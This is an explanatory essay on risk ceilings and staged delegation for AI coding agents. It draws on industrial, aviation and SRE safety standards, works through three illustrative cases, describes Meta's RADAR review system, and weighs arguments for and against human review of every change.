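Some losses are too large to offset with savings. Suppose leaving a code change unread saves $10 but has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5, so a firm that makes 12,000 changes a year would gain $60,000 a year on average, but it would face a 1.2% chance of the loss over ten years. If the loss bankrupted the firm, it could not make up the money through later savings, and the victims might never be repaid. The same reasoning applies to deaths and leaked medical records,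 which no later savings can undo.

Average error rates are also misleading when an attacker can trigger a fault at will, or when one fault hits every customer or many firms at once, because a firm could have a good average until such a failure happened.

For such harms, a firm needs a maximum rate that it will not exceed, however much it would save and however badly people perform. Staying below that maximum may not be enough. According to Koopman and Widen, British regulators commonly require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that standard, a firm that stayed below its maximum would still have to add a cheap check that prevented serious harm.

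### How other fields set ceilings

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. Engineers first estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety system, then decide how often they can tolerate it. The gap between the two determines the system's safety integrity level, or SIL. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these ranges:

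| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

IEC's (2022) overview of the standard gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about every 10 years. Reducing that risk by a factor of 80, to about one death in 800 years, requires a safety system that meets only SIL 1. The standard defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, so calculation alone can't determine the maximum tolerable risk.

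The specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents in a study of 34 control-system failures cited by the IEC, compared with 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small and comes from industrial plants and machinery, but it suggests that many failures would remain even if an agent wrote flawless code, and that people who delegate the coding should keep control of the specification.

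Aviation sets a separate ceiling for each level of severity. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. For a catastrophic failure, which could kill many people, the limit is about one in a billion. That famous number has a fairly rough origin:

1. In the 1960s, British regulators assessing Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
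2. They estimated that about 10% of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure, and divided the allowance equally. That gave each one a limit of one in a billion.

The ceiling came from a comparison with the existing accident record. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and asks manufacturers to check that failures they treat as independent really are.

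Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that nobody has an accepted way to measure software against such a limit, so aviation uses a guideline called DO-178C to control how people develop the code. Developers trace the code to written requirements, review it and test it, and the process gets stricter as the possible harm gets worse. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a programming tool without verifying its output must first qualify the tool. A language model would be hard to qualify because it can answer the same request differently each time.

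Web services use a looser limit called an error budget. If a service aims to handle 99.9% of requests correctly, its budget is 1,000 failures per million requests. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes how a Google team might respond after using up four weeks' budget. The team would stop all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service was back within its target. The policy, which states that it is not a punishment, also requires a formal review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

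Google's *Embracing Risk* treats the reliability target almost as a maximum too, because extra reliability slows down new features. In its example, raising a service with $1 million in revenue from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so the team shouldn't spend more than that on the improvement. This calculation leaves out the harm to users from failures. Google does recognise that the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. A contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures is annoying, but if it shows one user's contacts to another, the team should consider taking it offline. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* lists pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the few products for which 100% reliability is the right target.

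### Three cases

The numbers in this table are illustrations, and a real firm would have to work out its own.

| | Internal report tool | Payment service | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable rate | 10% of changes faulty | 10 wrong charges per million orders; a $10 million loss once in 200 years | One dangerous failure per 100 million hours |
| Evidence | A careful reading of 100 changes finds no more than four faulty | 300,000 orders on each release without a wrong charge; tests of the limits on losses | Development records; 3 million hours of bench tests; 300 simulated overdoses |
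| Checks | Automatic tests; no power to alter company data | A person reads all code that moves money; refund limits; staged release | A qualified person reads every change; a separate cut-off |
| Who answers for it | The manager who runs the tool | The head of payments, who can stop any release | The manufacturer, and a named engineer who signs each release |
| When to withdraw delegation | Sampled faults pass 10%, or the reports start to affect customers | Wrong charges exceed the budget, or any customer data leaks | Any dangerous failure or near miss, or a new model, until the firm repeats its checks |

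The internal tool produces weekly sales reports for the shop's managers. An escaped fault costs perhaps $200 in wasted time. If engineers have the same rates as before and the agent saves $10 a change, unread code breaks even at a fault rate of 10%, twice the engineers' rate. That higher rate is acceptable because the firm that receives the saving also bears the harm. But the tool's use may change. If the accounts department starts using the reports for tax returns, for example, a fault could cost far more than $200.

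The shop can measure wrong charges by the payment service fairly quickly. It could release the code to 1% of customers for a few hours and then to 10%. At a million orders a day, the 10% release would take three days to reach the 300,000 orders that the rule of three requires.

If the shop makes 2,000 changes a year to its payment code, a ceiling of one $10 million loss in 200 years allows one change in 400,000 to cause such a loss. The shop would have to make 1.2 million changes over 600 years without one to show that it had met the ceiling.

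The shop can reduce the size of the loss instead. An automatic limit could stop all refunds once they passed $50,000 in an hour. The shop can test this limit by deliberately triggering it, and agents shouldn't be able to change it. A refund limit doesn't prevent data leaks, so the shop should also restrict what data each part of the system can reach. Because neither safeguard covers everything, a person should still read the code that moves money, but the shop could let agents change the wording on the payment page with only spot checks.

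An infusion pump delivers drugs into a patient's vein, and a fault in its software could cause a fatal overdose. If hospitals run 10,000 pumps for 4,000 hours a year each, a rate of one dangerous failure per 100 million hours would mean one every two and a half years. Confirming that rate from use alone would require the pumps to treat patients for seven and a half years without a dangerous failure.

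Splitting the job makes the evidence much easier to get. Suppose the main software may fail dangerously once in a million hours, and a separate cut-off stops all but one in 100 of the resulting overdoses. Together they meet the ceiling if they fail independently. The manufacturer could test the first claim by running 1,000 pumps on a bench for about four months, and the second with 300 simulated overdoses. But if both parts share a misunderstanding about the dose, the cut-off might fail half the time, and the combined rate would be 50 times too high. The two tests can't rule that out. Different teams should therefore write the two parts, without using the same model for both, and a qualified person should read every change. (A real pump would also have to comply with IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software.)

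### Delegating in stages

A firm can delegate in stages, starting where faults do little harm and can be reversed, and giving agents more freedom as their record grows. After *n* changes without an incident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the incident rate. If the next stage also has *n* changes, the firm should expect at most about three incidents. So a simple rule is that the next stage should never have more changes than the agents have already made without an incident, and should go ahead only if the firm and its users could bear three incidents.

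Makers of driverless cars also start with small fleets and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* cites work by Bishop and others, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and think it is inevitable, because any claim of very high reliability may turn out to be wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their method, in which each stage depends on a cautious estimate of the chance of having no failures over a limited future period. Koopman and Widen point out the ethical problem that early deployment can put today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones. A software firm can reduce that problem by trying unread code on its own staff first.

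Meta already delegates code review in stages, on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that has merged more than 331,000 changes, some from engineers and some from automated tools. A risk score predicts which changes are likely to cause incidents, and an AI reviewer rejects any change in which it finds a sign of danger. People review the riskier changes.

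Each set of instructions for Meta's coding agent must qualify on its record over the previous 60 days. The set's changes must have caused no incidents, engineers must have reverted or rejected few of them, and enough must have merged to make the record meaningful. Meta limits how many changes from each set can merge per day and raises the limit, to as many as 2,000, for sets with a good record. It permanently blocks some sets that have caused incidents.

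Changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. But RADAR selects the safest changes, so these figures don't show that automated review is better than human review. In an example that Adams and colleagues give, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as unflagged ones, regardless of who reviewed them. Meta could make a fairer comparison by sending a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers. A 60-day record would also have been too short to reveal Microsoft's gateway fault.

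A firm should be as ready to reduce agents' freedom as to extend it. It could set an error budget for agents' changes, as teams do for software releases, and return those changes to human review when the budget runs out. A serious incident should bring back human review immediately, even if the average error rate is still good.

Delegation should also go back a stage when the firm adopts a new model. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines the related case of a driverless car with a clean record that moves to new conditions. In its example, 200 clean tests in the new conditions give 84.4% confidence that the car meets its target. Adding 1,000 clean tests from the old conditions raises this only to about 89.9%, and more old tests would barely help. The firm has to measure both *p* and *d* again, since the old checks may not suit the new model's mistakes. *Assessing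 Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that changes to a car's learned driving software similarly alter the failures that its safety system has to handle.

### Too cautious or too lax?

Supporters of faster delegation will say that these rules give up much of the benefit of using agents. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) argues that having a person read every line limits agents' output to what people can review. He cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous agents raised the number of recorded code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Review delays can also do harm. If a security fix waits three days for a reviewer, attackers have three more days to use the flaw.

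Bhati proposes matching the checks to the risk, as staged delegation does. Human review also takes little time if only a small part of the code needs it. Two thousand payment changes a year is about eight per working day. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take half of one engineer's time. If agents made ten times as many changes, the shop would need five full-time reviewers and would have to decide whether it needed that many changes to its payment code. Urgent security fixes could go out after automatic checks, with a person reading them the same day.

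Others would never release code without a human reader, and many reviewers share some of that caution. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation, even when the tests had passed. This gap appeared for all eight kinds of change in the survey and was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. But Meta's AI reviewer treats refactoring as a sign that a change is safe. The survey measures reviewers' attitudes and can't show that they are right about the risk.

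People who insist that an engineer read every change are right about the pump, but the practice is hard to justify for the report tool. At a fault rate of 10%, raising the share of the tool's faults caught from 30% to 60% would save $6 a change, which pays for only a few minutes of an engineer's time.

The best argument in *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* for reading even low-risk code is that its problems build up. A driving mistake that causes no crash usually has no effect on the next trip, but later changes are built on a poor design choice in code. The post therefore recommends that people keep judging every change. A fault rate per change would miss this gradual damage, but a firm can watch for it by tracking how long similar jobs take and having an engineer read the whole program from time to time. If adding a column to the sales report took an hour in spring and takes a day by autumn, the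 code has got worse, even if every change passed its tests.
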